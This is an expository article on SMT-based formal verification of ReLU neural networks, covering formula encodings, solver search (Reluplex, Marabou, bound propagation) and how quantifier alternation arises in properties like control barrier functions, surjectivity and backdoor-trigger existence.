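# Quantifier Alternation and Quantifier Elimination in SMT-Based Verification of Neural Networks

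## How a neural-network property becomes a satisfiability question

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a given property on every input in some range. The range usually contains infinitely many points, so running the network on examples cannot prove the property. An early test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which engineers trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out that such testing is not enough to prove that a network has no faulty behaviour, because its inputs vary continuously.

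One family of verification methods translates the network and the property into a single logical formula and passes it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver decides whether a formula over some theory, here real arithmetic, has a satisfying assignment, meaning values for its variables that make it true. For the most common kind of network, the translation is exact and fairly simple. It works directly for properties that hold "for all" inputs but fails for properties that nest "there exists" inside "for all".

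### From network to formula

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons, and values pass through it in one direction only. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. The one that matters here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. In matrix form, layer i computes

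V_i = ReLU(W_i · V_{i−1} + B_i),

where ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output layer often leaves the ReLU out. Training fixes the weights W and the biases B, and from then on the network is an ordinary mathematical function from n input numbers to m output numbers.

About the smallest network worth studying has two inputs and one neuron, with weights 1 and −1 and bias 0:

f(x, u) = ReLU(x − u).

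To express f as a formula, give the neuron two variables, s for its weighted sum and z for its output, and write one constraint for each step of the computation (∧ means "and", ∨ means "or"):

s = x − u

(s ≥ 0 ∧ z = s) ∨ (s ≤ 0 ∧ z = 0)

The left half of the second line is the active case, where the neuron outputs its sum, and the right half is the inactive case, where it outputs zero. At s = 0 both halves hold and give the same z, so the overlap is harmless. Larger networks need more variables and constraints of the same kind. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses variables for the inputs, the outputs and the neurons in between, an equation for every weighted sum, a ReLU constraint for every hidden neuron, and bounds on the inputs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so its encoding has 300 two-case constraints.

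All of this can be expressed in linear real arithmetic (LRA), the logic of real numbers with addition, order and multiplication only by constants. A weighted sum fits because the weights are constants. If they were unknown, as they are during training, their products with neuron values would fall outside LRA. ReLU fits because it consists of two linear pieces, which "or" can join.

In the formula x > u, both variables are free, meaning that the formula is true or false only once they have values. In "for all x, x > u", the quantifier "for all" binds x, and only u remains free. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment to its free variables makes it true, and valid if every assignment does. So x > u is satisfiable but not valid, while x > u ∨ x ≤ u is valid. A formula with no "for all" or "there exists" is quantifier-free, and all its variables are free. The quantifier-free part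 of LRA is called QF_LRA. SMT-LIB, the reference for the input language of SMT solvers, describes it as Boolean combinations of inequations between linear polynomials over real variables. The encoding of f above is a QF_LRA formula.

### The verification condition and its negation

Suppose the property to prove is that f(x, u) ≤ 1 for all x and u in [0,1]. The next step is to write down the verification condition, a formula that is valid exactly when the network has the property. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as the result of compiling the network and the property together, and note that it typically lands in the quantifier-free part of real arithmetic. For f it is an implication:

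[0 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 ∧ s = x − u ∧ ((s ≥ 0 ∧ z = s) ∨ (s ≤ 0 ∧ z = 0))] → z ≤ 1

Whenever the inputs lie in the range and s and z are the values the network computes from them, z is at most 1.

The original property involves only x and u, but the formula also contains s and z. For each choice of x and u, the network's constraints allow exactly one value of s and one of z, so an assignment that satisfies those constraints describes one run of the network. The formula is therefore valid for all x, u, s and z exactly when the property is true for all inputs.

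A solver, however, looks for one assignment that makes a formula true, and validity concerns all assignments at once. Negation closes the gap. A statement P holds for every assignment exactly when no assignment makes "not P" true, just as "all the lamps work" is true exactly when nobody can find a broken one. So the verifier hands over the negation of the verification condition. An implication A → B fails only when A is true and B is false, which gives the query

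0 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 ∧ s = x − u ∧ ((s ≥ 0 ∧ z = s) ∨ (s ≤ 0 ∧ z = 0)) ∧ z > 1.

The query describes a counterexample: an input in the permitted range, the network's computation on that input, and an output that violates the property. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, Gokavarapu (2025) writes this query for a network with L layers using an explicit quantifier, as "there exists x in D" followed by the layer equations and the negated safety condition. The solver needs no explicit quantifier because it already checks whether satisfying values exist for the free variables.

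The reduction to satisfiability requires every quantifier in the property to be a "for all". Negating the property turns each one into "there exists", and the solver searches for values of all the quantified variables together.

### What SAT and UNSAT mean

If the query has a solution, the solver returns SAT, and the property is false. If it has none, the solver returns UNSAT, and the property holds on the entire input range. Newcomers tend to find this confusing because "satisfiable" sounds like a good result, but the convention is nearly universal. *Learning to Split* (2025) defines the output condition as an undesirable behaviour, so SAT means that the network exhibits it. The annual competition of network verifiers uses the same convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that specifications,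 written in a common language called VNN-LIB, define counterexamples, and that a property counts as proven when its specification is unsatisfiable. If a solver runs out of time, the property remains undecided.

A SAT answer shows that the property as written is false, and people must then decide whether that matters. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues got SAT for 35 of the networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable and the property too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so if that was a turn, they may keep advising a turn even when the other aircraft is far away.

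A SAT answer is also easier to check than an UNSAT answer. The solver returns input values with a SAT answer, so anyone can check it by running the network on them. An UNSAT answer has no such witness, and a full proof of it can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains for Marabou, a widely used solver.

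The formula and the deployed program can also disagree near the boundary of a property, because the formula uses exact real numbers while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. The organisers of the 2026 competition therefore checked each submitted counterexample against the original specification in one fixed software environment. An input that violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the outputs earned points but did not count as proof that a competing tool's UNSAT result was wrong. Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise and concede that borderline cases have no verdict independent of the implementation.

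### The query worked by hand

The query for f is small enough to settle on paper. Its only "or" is the ReLU constraint, so there are two cases.

*Inactive neuron.* Here z = 0. The query also demands z > 1, so 0 would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

If the neuron is active, then z = s = x − u, so x − u would have to exceed 1. But x is at most 1 and u is at least 0, which makes x − u at most 1, so this case is also impossible.

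No case is left, so the query is UNSAT, and therefore f(x, u) ≤ 1 holds for all x and u in [0,1].

The slightly stronger property "f(x, u) < 1 on the same range" gets the opposite answer. The last part of the query becomes z ≥ 1. The inactive case still has no solution, but the active case now has the solution x = 1, u = 0, s = 1, z = 1. The solver would return SAT with these values, and evaluating f(1, 0) confirms them.

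### How a solver searches

SMT solvers automate the same procedure. Most use an architecture called DPLL(T), where T stands for the theory. A Boolean search engine chooses which side of each "or" to try, and a theory solver checks whether the constraints chosen so far, which contain no "or", can hold together. If they cannot, the engine backtracks and tries another combination. Modern engines also record the reason for the failure so as not to repeat it.

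For linear real arithmetic, the theory solver is usually a version of the simplex method, an algorithm from linear programming. Dutertre and de Moura, in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, adapted it to this role, with fast backtracking and a way to handle strict inequalities such as z > 1. Their algorithm became the core of linear reasoning in nearly every leading SMT solver, according to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*. Simplex keeps a current value and lower and upper bounds for every variable. It repeatedly picks a variable that is out of bounds and adjusts it, rewriting the equations where necessary so that other variables change to compensate. It stops when every variable is within bounds, or when one is out of bounds and no other variable can move within its own bounds to correct it.

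Running simplex once for every combination of active and inactive neurons would take up to 2ⁿ runs for n neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Reluplex (from "ReLU" and "simplex") postpones splitting neurons into active and inactive cases. It lets a neuron's output z temporarily differ from ReLU(s), treats the mismatch as another violation to repair, and splits the neuron only when repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five repairs per neuron in their experiments.

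The satisfiable query "can f reach at least 0.5 for x and u in [0,1]?" illustrates the repairs on the example network. The equation s = x − u is encoded with an auxiliary variable a = s − x + u, whose lower and upper bounds are both 0. All variables start at zero.

| Step | x | u | s | z | a | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | z is below 0.5 |
| Raise z to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | z differs from ReLU(s) |
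| Raise s to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | a is not 0 |
| Solve the equation for x, reset a to 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |

The last step is a simplex pivot. It rewrites the equation as x = s + u − a, so that a can change and x changes with it. The procedure returns SAT with x = 0.5 and u = 0, without splitting on whether the neuron is active. Katz and colleagues' worked example, on a network with two hidden neurons, also ends without a split.

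Katz and colleagues first posed eight simple satisfiable queries on the real networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Among the general-purpose SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Harder properties took Reluplex much longer. For one of them, it returned UNSAT on 41 networks after a total of about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and timed out on four more. The number of splits was still a tiny fraction of the number of possible combinations of ReLU states.

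Much of the saving came from bounds. If x and u both lie in [0, 1], then s = x − u lies in [−1, 1], and z therefore lies in [0, 1]. This rules out z > 1, so a solver that computes bounds first can answer the hand-worked query without looking at the two cases. Bounds also identify neurons that need no split. If a neuron's sum is positive throughout the range, the neuron is always active and its "or" disappears. A neuron whose sum can take either sign, like the one in f, is unstable, and only unstable neurons can force a split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds settled the rest.

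Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example in which bounds and splits both have to do some work. The inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2], and the network computes

x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1.

To prove that x₅ ≤ 0, the solver searches for an input that gives x₅ > 0. Bounds alone give x₅ ≤ 1, which doesn't rule out such an input. The solver then assumes x₄ is inactive, which lowers the bound to x₅ ≤ −1. This contradicts x₅ > 0, so x₄ must be active. That forces x₃ to be at least 0.5, so x₃ is also active and the solver doesn't need to guess its state. With both neurons active, the output is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which never exceeds −0.5 in the given range. The query is therefore UNSAT, and the solver has examined two cases out of a possible four.

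Marabou, the best-known descendant of Reluplex, began as a re-implementation of it from scratch. It still performs case analysis on the neurons, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) reports that a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced the Reluplex repairs as the default at each stage of the search. DeepSoI tries to reduce to zero the total amount by which the current values violate the ReLU constraints. When it has to split, it picks the neuron with the largest estimated effect on that total. Marabou also recomputes bounds for the whole network at each new search state.

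The same case tree can also serve as a proof. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, built a verifier on top of Marabou that records, for an UNSAT answer, every split it made and, at the end of each branch, a set of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an explicit contradiction. In the active case of f, for example, adding x ≤ 1 to −u ≤ 0 gives x − u ≤ 1, which contradicts the requirement that x − u be greater than 1. A separate program then checks the arithmetic. Over 99% of PICID's proofs passed, and for the one query it got wrong, the proof helped identify the steps that may have caused the error. Such checks are useful because most verifiers calculate in floating point and occasionally return wrong answers, but few tools offer them so far.

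Most of today's fastest verifiers rely mainly on bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the best-performing tools are converging on linear bound propagation inside a branch-and-bound search. Linear bound propagation carries linear upper and lower bounds through the layers on graphics processors. The search splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, then bounds each part again. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, works this way. Marabou was not among the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list.

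## Which neural-network properties alternate quantifiers

A property that nests "there exists" inside "for all" does not become a plain search when negated, because the "there exists" turns into a "for all". English wording is a poor guide to which properties have this problem, so one has to write down the formula and check the order of its quantifiers. For example, "the network treats similar applicants alike" and "the controller always has a safe move" sound equally simple, but only the second mixes the two quantifiers.

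### Blocks and alternations

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there exists". Every formula of first-order logic has an equivalent version with all its quantifiers in front, followed by a quantifier-free part. In that version, a quantifier block is a run of consecutive quantifiers of the same kind, and an alternation is a change of kind from one block to the next. So ∀x ∀x′ P has one block and no alternation, ∀x ∃u P has two blocks and one alternation, and ∃τ ∀x ∃z P has three blocks and two alternations. A block can contain any number of variables, so "for all images" is a single block even though an image has thousands of pixels, each with its own variable.

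Restricting a variable to a range does not add a quantifier. "For all x in [0,2], P" abbreviates ∀x (0 ≤ x ≤ 2 → P), and "there exists u in [0,1] with P" abbreviates ∃u (0 ≤ u ≤ 1 ∧ P). It is easy to write → after ∃ by mistake, but ∃u (0 ≤ u ≤ 1 → P) is true whatever P is, because u = 5 makes 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 false and therefore the implication true.

Inside a block, the order of the variables makes no difference. Across blocks it does, as the small network f(x, u) = ReLU(x − u) shows. Take the statement

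for all x in [1,2] there exists u in [0,1] with f(x, u) = 1.

This is true because u = x − 1 lies in the permitted range and makes the output 1. With the quantifiers swapped, the statement becomes "there exists u in [0,1] such that for all x in [1,2], f(x, u) = 1", which is false because u would have to be 0 when x = 1 and 1 when x = 2. When ∃u comes after ∀x, u may depend on x, but when it comes before ∀x, a single u must work for every x. The ∃∀ version therefore implies the ∀∃ version, but not the reverse.

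Negating a formula turns each ∀ block into an ∃ block and vice versa but keeps the number of blocks the same, so ∀∃ becomes ∃∀ and still has an alternation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies network properties by their quantifier prefix, the sequence of these blocks, because the prefix determines how hard questions about inputs can be in the worst case.

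### Properties with a single block

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) defines the properties used in verification competitions as formulas of the form ∀x (x satisfies φ → N(x) satisfies ψ), where φ describes the permitted inputs of a network N and ψ the acceptable outputs. The best-known instance is local robustness, which requires that small changes to one particular input x* do not change the network's classification. Xie and colleagues require every x within distance ε of x* to get the same class as x*. Because x* is a known input, such as a photograph, its coordinates are constants in the formula and its class can be computed beforehand.

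Many other properties compare two or more inputs, none of them known in advance. Computer scientists call these hyperproperties. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) collects several for neural networks. The table gives formulas for the main cases, where ‖·‖ denotes the largest absolute value among a vector's coordinates. Linear arithmetic can express this norm.

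| Property | Formula | Network copies |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | ∀x: ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε → class(x) = class(x*) | one |
| Global robustness | ∀x ∀x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ → ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ ε | two |
| Lipschitz continuity | ∀x ∀x′: ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ | two |
| Monotonicity in input i | ∀x ∀x′: (x′ is x with coordinate i increased) → N(x) ≤ N(x′) | two |
| Individual fairness | ∀x ∀x′: (x and x′ differ only in the sensitive feature) → N(x) = N(x′) | two |
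| Equivalence | ∀x: N₁(x) = N₂(x) | one of each network |

Every formula in the table has exactly one quantifier block. Comparing inputs adds variables and copies of the network, each with its own neurons and possible case splits, but the same ∀ binds all the new variables.

To prove that f never decreases as x grows, for example, the verifier encodes f twice with a shared u and looks for a counterexample:

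x ≤ x′ ∧ z = ReLU(x − u) ∧ z′ = ReLU(x′ − u) ∧ z > z′

This is a quantifier-free query with five free variables (ReLU abbreviates the two cases). It has no solution. Since z′ is never negative, z would have to be positive to exceed z′, so the first copy's neuron would be active and z would equal x − u. But z′ is at least x′ − u, which is at least x − u, so z cannot exceed z′.

Boetius and Leue generalize this doubling, known as self-composition, by building one large network from three parts. An input network generates the tuple of inputs to compare, several copies of the network under test process them, and an output network computes a score that is non-negative exactly when the property holds for that tuple. For monotonicity, the input network sorts the two values of coordinate i using a minimum and a maximum, where max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. Boetius and Leue construct the input and output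 networks by hand, without training, to match the property exactly. A verifier that accepts general computation graphs, such as α,β-CROWN, can then check whether the large network's output is non-negative on a box of inputs.

If global robustness required every two nearby inputs to have the same class, any two inputs connected by a chain of small steps would also share a class, and the classifier would be constant. Boetius and Leue therefore describe two alternatives. One limits the change in the output scores, as in the table. The other adds an output class for "not robust here" and exempts any pair in which at least one input receives it. Their monotonicity formula is stricter than ordinary monotonicity. It applies whenever coordinate i of x′ is at least that of x, even if the other coordinates differ, so any two inputs that agree in coordinate i must have equal outputs. The table uses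 Wurm's version, in which only coordinate i changes.

Fairness can be encoded in different ways within one quantifier block. Xie and colleagues compare two inputs that agree on everything except a sensitive feature such as sex. Boetius and Leue use a single input x and one copy of the network for each of the feature's A possible values, and require all copies to choose the same class. They consider this criterion too simple for real use, since a network that does not take the sensitive feature as input satisfies it trivially.

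Wurm's non-interference property, taken from computer security, is closely related. It requires that two inputs with the same public coordinates produce equal outputs, whatever their secret coordinates are. Duplicating the secret coordinates gives two networks to compare, N(public, secret) and N(public, secret′), so a tool that can decide equivalence can also decide non-interference. But Wurm considers the property too brittle for trained networks. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will usually violate it, typically by a margin too small to matter.

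Some hyperproperties alternate quantifiers. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, study hyperproperties of finite-state systems rather than neural networks and find the same distinction between those with and without alternation. Self-composition handles those without it, but a property such as "for every run there is a matching run" needs other methods.

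### "For all, there exists"

Wurm's more forgiving version of non-interference crosses that line. Let A₁ and A₂ be two populations of inputs, for example with and without a protected attribute. Output indistinguishability requires

∀x in A₁ ∃x′ in A₂: the distance between N(x) and N(x′) is at most δ,

and the same with the populations exchanged. Every output that one population can produce must have a close match from the other, so an observer who sees only outputs can hardly tell the populations apart. Changing the ∃ to ∀ would leave a single block, but it would also require every output from A₁ to be close to every output from A₂, which a useful network rarely satisfies.

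Surjectivity is the simplest example of the ∀∃ pattern. A function is surjective if it reaches every possible output: ∀y ∃x f(x) = y. A surjective model can therefore produce any output, including unwanted ones, if given the right input. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies this property for modern architectures, using mathematical proof rather than a solver. It analyses the building blocks separately with differential topology, then uses the fact that a composition of surjective functions is surjective. A block that is usually surjective may not be for particular weights. For instance, an attention layer whose value matrix is zero always outputs zero.

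The documentation of Vehicle, a language for writing network specifications and compiling them for a verifier, uses the same formula as an example of what the tool rejects. According to its *Quantifiers* page, a single property must not combine "forall" and "exists" if both range over infinite sets. Moving the "exists" into a helper function does not avoid the restriction, because the combined formula is the same.

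Whether a network is surjective depends on the range of y. The network f(x, u) = ReLU(x − u) is not surjective onto the real numbers, because no input gives −1. But with inputs in [0,1], it reaches every y in [0,1], because x = y and u = 0 gives y.

In control problems, "there exists" usually ranges over the available actions. A control barrier function b defines a region of states x, those with b(x) ≥ 0, where a controller should be able to keep the system indefinitely. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) considers the case where b is a ReLU network and the control inputs u must satisfy linear constraints Au ≤ c. Verifying b means showing that every state in the region is safe and that there exists a control policy that never lets the system leave the region.

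The safety part is an ordinary single-block property. The policy part has the first-order form ∀x ∃u, meaning that every state x has a suitable control input u. It looks like ∃∀ when stated as "there exists a policy that works for all states", but a policy is a function from states to control inputs, and variables in linear real arithmetic stand for numbers, not functions. If the policy may be any function, the two statements are equivalent, because a suitable policy exists exactly when each state has a suitable control input. Requiring the policy to be continuous would break this equivalence, because the control inputs could no longer be chosen independently for each state. *SEEV* (2024), which trains and verifies such barrier functions, also states its condition as the existence of a u in the permitted set.

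Wurm gives another ∀∃ property, universal vulnerability, meaning that a classifier is robust nowhere:

∀x in A ∃τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ ε: class(x + τ) ≠ class(x).

An adversarial evaluation that successfully attacks every test image establishes this only for those images, whereas the formula covers all inputs in A. Each x may have its own perturbation τ, whereas a "universal adversarial perturbation" in the machine-learning literature is a single perturbation that fools the network on most inputs.

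### "There exists, for all"

Negating universal vulnerability gives an ∃∀ property: there exists an x in A such that for all τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ ε, class(x + τ) = class(x). That is, A contains a point around which the classification is constant within radius ε. The solver would have to find this point, whereas in local robustness verification it is given.

Other properties of this kind look for a parameter that works for every input. In a typical backdoor attack, someone manipulates the training data so that a small patch of pixels forces the network to output a chosen class j, whatever the rest of the image contains. Wurm writes the question whether such a patch exists as

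∃τ ∀x in A: class(x with τ written over the patch) = j.

Fixing τ leaves an ordinary property with a single quantifier block, so a verifier can test any suspected trigger. Finding a trigger, or ruling out all of them, requires the outer ∃.

*Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) poses a similarly structured problem in robotics. The task is to find a number of steps H and a neural controller from a given collection such that, from every initial state in a set, the system remains in a permitted region until step H and is then in the target region. Unlike in the barrier-function problem, "there exists a controller" belongs in front, because the candidates are given and a single one has to work for all initial states.

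Network repair puts the weights themselves under the quantifier. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, start from the ordinary property for a network with fixed weights w,

∀x: C_in(x) → C_out(f_w, x),

where C_in and C_out are the constraints on inputs and outputs. If the property is false, they look for new weights ŵ that make it true:

∃ŵ ∀x: C_in(x) → C_out(f_ŵ, x).

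This formula is difficult for two separate reasons. Its quantifiers alternate, and ŵ multiplies the neuron values, which takes the formula outside LRA. Either difficulty can occur without the other. For example, Wurm's fault-injection problem is to decide whether some corruption θ of the stored weights, together with some input x, can drive the network to an unsafe output. The quantifiers ∃θ ∃x form a single block, so they don't alternate, but the formula still contains products of weights and neuron values.

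Restricting which weights may change can remove both difficulties. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) repairs a network N so that the new version N′ satisfies −0.8 ≤ N′(x) ≤ −0.4 for all x in [0.5, 1.5]. The method separates the parameters that determine a neuron's value from those that determine whether it is active, and changes only the value parameters, so the network's linear pieces keep their boundaries. On each piece the output is a linear function of x, so it stays within the limits everywhere if it does at the corners. The example has a boundary at x = 1, so the "for all x" reduces to constraints at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with 1 checked once for each of the two pieces that meet there.

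Explanations of individual classifications can have the ∃∀ form as well. A set S of input features explains why the network gave x* its class if fixing those features is enough to guarantee the class. The question whether at most k features suffice is then

∃S with at most k features ∀x: (x agrees with x* on S) → class(x) = class(x*).

Without the limit k, the set of all features would always be an answer. S ranges over finitely many sets, so this ∃ is easier to eliminate than one over the real numbers.

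### Alternations that disappear

Hidden neurons seem to introduce a "there exists" into every property. Suppose an encoder network maps an input x to a vector z = enc(x), and the property P(x, z) should hold for all x. It seems natural to write

∀x ∃z: z = enc(x) ∧ P(x, z),

since the network does produce some z. The prefix is now ∀∃. But an equivalent formula has only one block:

∀x ∀z: z = enc(x) → P(x, z).

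The two versions are equivalent because enc(x) is exactly one vector. In the ∃ version, z can only be that vector, so the formula is true if and only if the vector satisfies P. In the ∀ version, any other z makes the premise false and the implication true, which leaves the same condition. The verification condition in the previous section used the ∀ version for the neuron variables s and z, which is why its negation was quantifier-free.

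The equivalence depends on each x having exactly one value of z. If a verifier replaces a ReLU with upper and lower bounds, as many do for speed, several values of z become possible for the same x. The ∀ version covers the true value along with the spurious ones, so proving it still proves the property. Proving the ∃ version might not, because the proof could rest on a spurious value.

The choice determines whether a third quantifier block appears in properties that already have an alternation. In the table, z stands for all the network's neurons.

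| Property without neurons | Neurons under ∀ | Neurons under ∃ |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x (robustness) | ∀x ∀z, one block | ∀x ∃z, two blocks |
| ∃τ ∀x (backdoor trigger) | ∃τ ∀x ∀z, two blocks | ∃τ ∀x ∃z, three blocks |
| ∀x ∃u (safe control input) | ∀x ∃u ∀z, three blocks | ∀x ∃u ∃z, two blocks |

Neurons should take the same quantifier as the variables that determine them. If those variables belong to different quantifier blocks, the neurons should take the quantifier of the innermost block. Wurm proves that, for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, writing out every neuron this way never adds quantifier blocks to the property's formula. Any alternation in the final formula therefore comes from the property, not from the network's depth.

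A formula can also contain both quantifiers without either depending on the other, as in (∀x P(x)) ∧ (∃y Q(y)), where y does not occur in P and x does not occur in Q. The quantifiers can be moved to the front in either order, ∀x ∃y or ∃y ∀x, without changing the meaning. In practice there is no reason to move them. The verifier runs one query for an x that violates P and another for a y that satisfies Q, and the formula is true if the first returns UNSAT and the second returns SAT.

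Vehicle's documentation permits this if the user writes the parts as two properties. In its example, one property states that some input gives an output of at least 2, and the other states that every input gives an output between 1 and 3. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) describes how the tool translates a specification into a tree of separate queries. Each query is implicitly existential over the network's inputs and outputs (*Vehicle*, 2024), and Marabou solves the queries one by one. The paper states explicitly that the translation does not let users verify anything beyond what Marabou supports.

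Splitting stops working when the two parts share a variable. In ∀x (P(x) ∧ ∃u Q(x, u)), the verifier can check P separately, but ∀x ∃u Q(x, u) remains. The barrier-function problem has this structure. The verifier can separately check that all states in the region are safe, but the search for a control input in each state still alternates quantifiers.

Occasionally a real dependence disappears for a deeper reason. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show this for the surjectivity of networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a single output. Suppose first that all biases are zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number then multiplies the output by the same number. If some input v gives the output 2, then 5v gives 10, and suitable multiples of v reach every positive number. In the same way, one input with a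 negative output is enough to reach every negative number, and the zero input gives zero. So the formula ∀y ∃x φ(x) = y, where φ is the network, is equivalent to

(∃v: φ(v) > 0) ∧ (∃v′: φ(v′) < 0),

which consists of two ordinary queries. The network ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), for example, passes with v = (1, 0) and v′ = (0, 1). Biases in the hidden layer do not change the answer, because such a network is surjective exactly when its bias-free version is. For two or more outputs, Froese and colleagues have no similar shortcut and suspect that the problem is harder.

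### An alternating property of the small network

The example for the following sections is a property of the same network, f(x, u) = ReLU(x − u):

for all x in [0,2] there exists u in [0,1] with ReLU(x − u) ≤ 1.

One can think of x as a disturbance and u as a correction of limited strength. The network outputs the part of the disturbance that remains after the correction, or zero if the correction is larger than the disturbance. The property is that for every disturbance, some permitted correction brings the output down to 1 or less.

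With the neuron written out, the formula is

∀x [0 ≤ x ≤ 2 → ∃u ∃s ∃z (0 ≤ u ≤ 1 ∧ s = x − u ∧ ((s ≥ 0 ∧ z = s) ∨ (s ≤ 0 ∧ z = 0)) ∧ z ≤ 1)].

The variables s and z depend on both x and u, so they join u under ∃, and the prefix has two blocks.

The property is true because the disturbance is at most 2, so a full correction of u = 1 always leaves at most 1. Smaller disturbances allow more choices of u. At x = 0.5 any u in [0,1] works, while at x = 2 only u = 1 does. Because u = 1 works for every x in the range, the stronger statement with ∃u before ∀x is also true, unlike in the earlier example with f(x, u) = 1.

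If x may range over [0,3], the property fails, because for every x above 2 the remainder is at least x − 1 and therefore greater than 1. At x = 3, for example, even the full correction leaves 2.

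## Why a satisfiability solver cannot answer an alternating question

A satisfiability solver looks for one assignment of numbers to variables. The property of the small network,

for all x in [0,2] there exists u in [0,1] with ReLU(x − u) ≤ 1,

needs a suitable u for each of infinitely many values of x. Negating the property does not remove this mismatch, and deleting the inner quantifier produces a formula that the solver accepts but that asks a different question. None of this makes the property undecidable. Algorithms exist that settle every sentence of linear real arithmetic, however its quantifiers are arranged. The obstacles are what those algorithms cost and the fact that network verifiers do not support such sentences.

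### One point against a whole response

Suppose a solver receives the constraints 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 and f(x, u) ≤ 1, and returns x = 2, u = 1. Running the network confirms that f(2, 1) = 1, so a permitted correction exists for the disturbance 2. This does not show whether one exists for x = 1.7 or any other disturbance. Proving the property requires a function that gives a correction for every x, but a satisfying assignment gives only a single number for u. The constant function u = 1 would work, as would u = ReLU(x − 1), which corrects only as much as necessary.

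With x plotted horizontally and u vertically, the permitted pairs fill a rectangle two units wide and one unit high. The pairs with f(x, u) > 1 form a triangle in the lower right, with corners (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the rest of the rectangle is good. The solver checks only whether the good region contains a point, whereas the property requires every vertical line through the rectangle to meet that region. The line at x = 2 meets it only at its top end. If x may go up to 3, the lines to the right of x = 2 miss the good region, so the property fails even though the region still contains points.

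Fixing the disturbance x removes the alternation. At x = 1.7, the only variable left is u, and the solver can return u = 0.7. Repeating this for many values of x proves the property only for those values, so it is a complete proof only if x has finitely many possible values. If the disturbances range over [0, 2.1], for example, the tests at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 all succeed, but no permitted correction is enough for any disturbance above 2. A finer grid would find this gap but could miss a narrower one.

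### Negation keeps the alternation

Negating the correction property gives

there exists x in [0,2] such that for all u in [0,1], ReLU(x − u) > 1.

The search for x now has the right form, but each candidate x has to pass a test over all u. This changes what a counterexample is. With a single quantifier block, anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. Now take the false version of the property, with x in [0,3], and the candidate x = 3. Running the network with u = 1 gives 2, which rules out one correction. To rule out all of them, a verifier has to show that the query

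0 ≤ u ≤ 1 ∧ f(3, u) ≤ 1

is UNSAT. Confirming one counterexample therefore takes a complete verification run, and finding it may take many more. Some procedures do exactly this, with one solver call proposing values of x and another testing them, but then the answer comes from the loop around the solver and not from a single query.

### Errors from dropping the inner quantifier

A satisfiability solver may choose values for all free variables of a quantifier-free formula. Deleting "there exists u" and submitting the rest therefore lets the solver choose u together with x. The result depends on whether the query describes a violation or a success.

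The violation query is satisfied by any x and u with f(x, u) > 1. A solver may return x = 2, u = 0, where the output is 2. This is a false counterexample, because the correction u = 1 works for the disturbance x = 2. The query tests the stronger property that f(x, u) ≤ 1 for all x and all u, which requires every correction to work for every disturbance.

In the success query, the solver searches for an x and a u such that f(x, u) ≤ 1. It may return x = 0, u = 0, which confirms the property for only one disturbance, x = 0, where no correction is needed. The query tests only whether some x has a suitable u.

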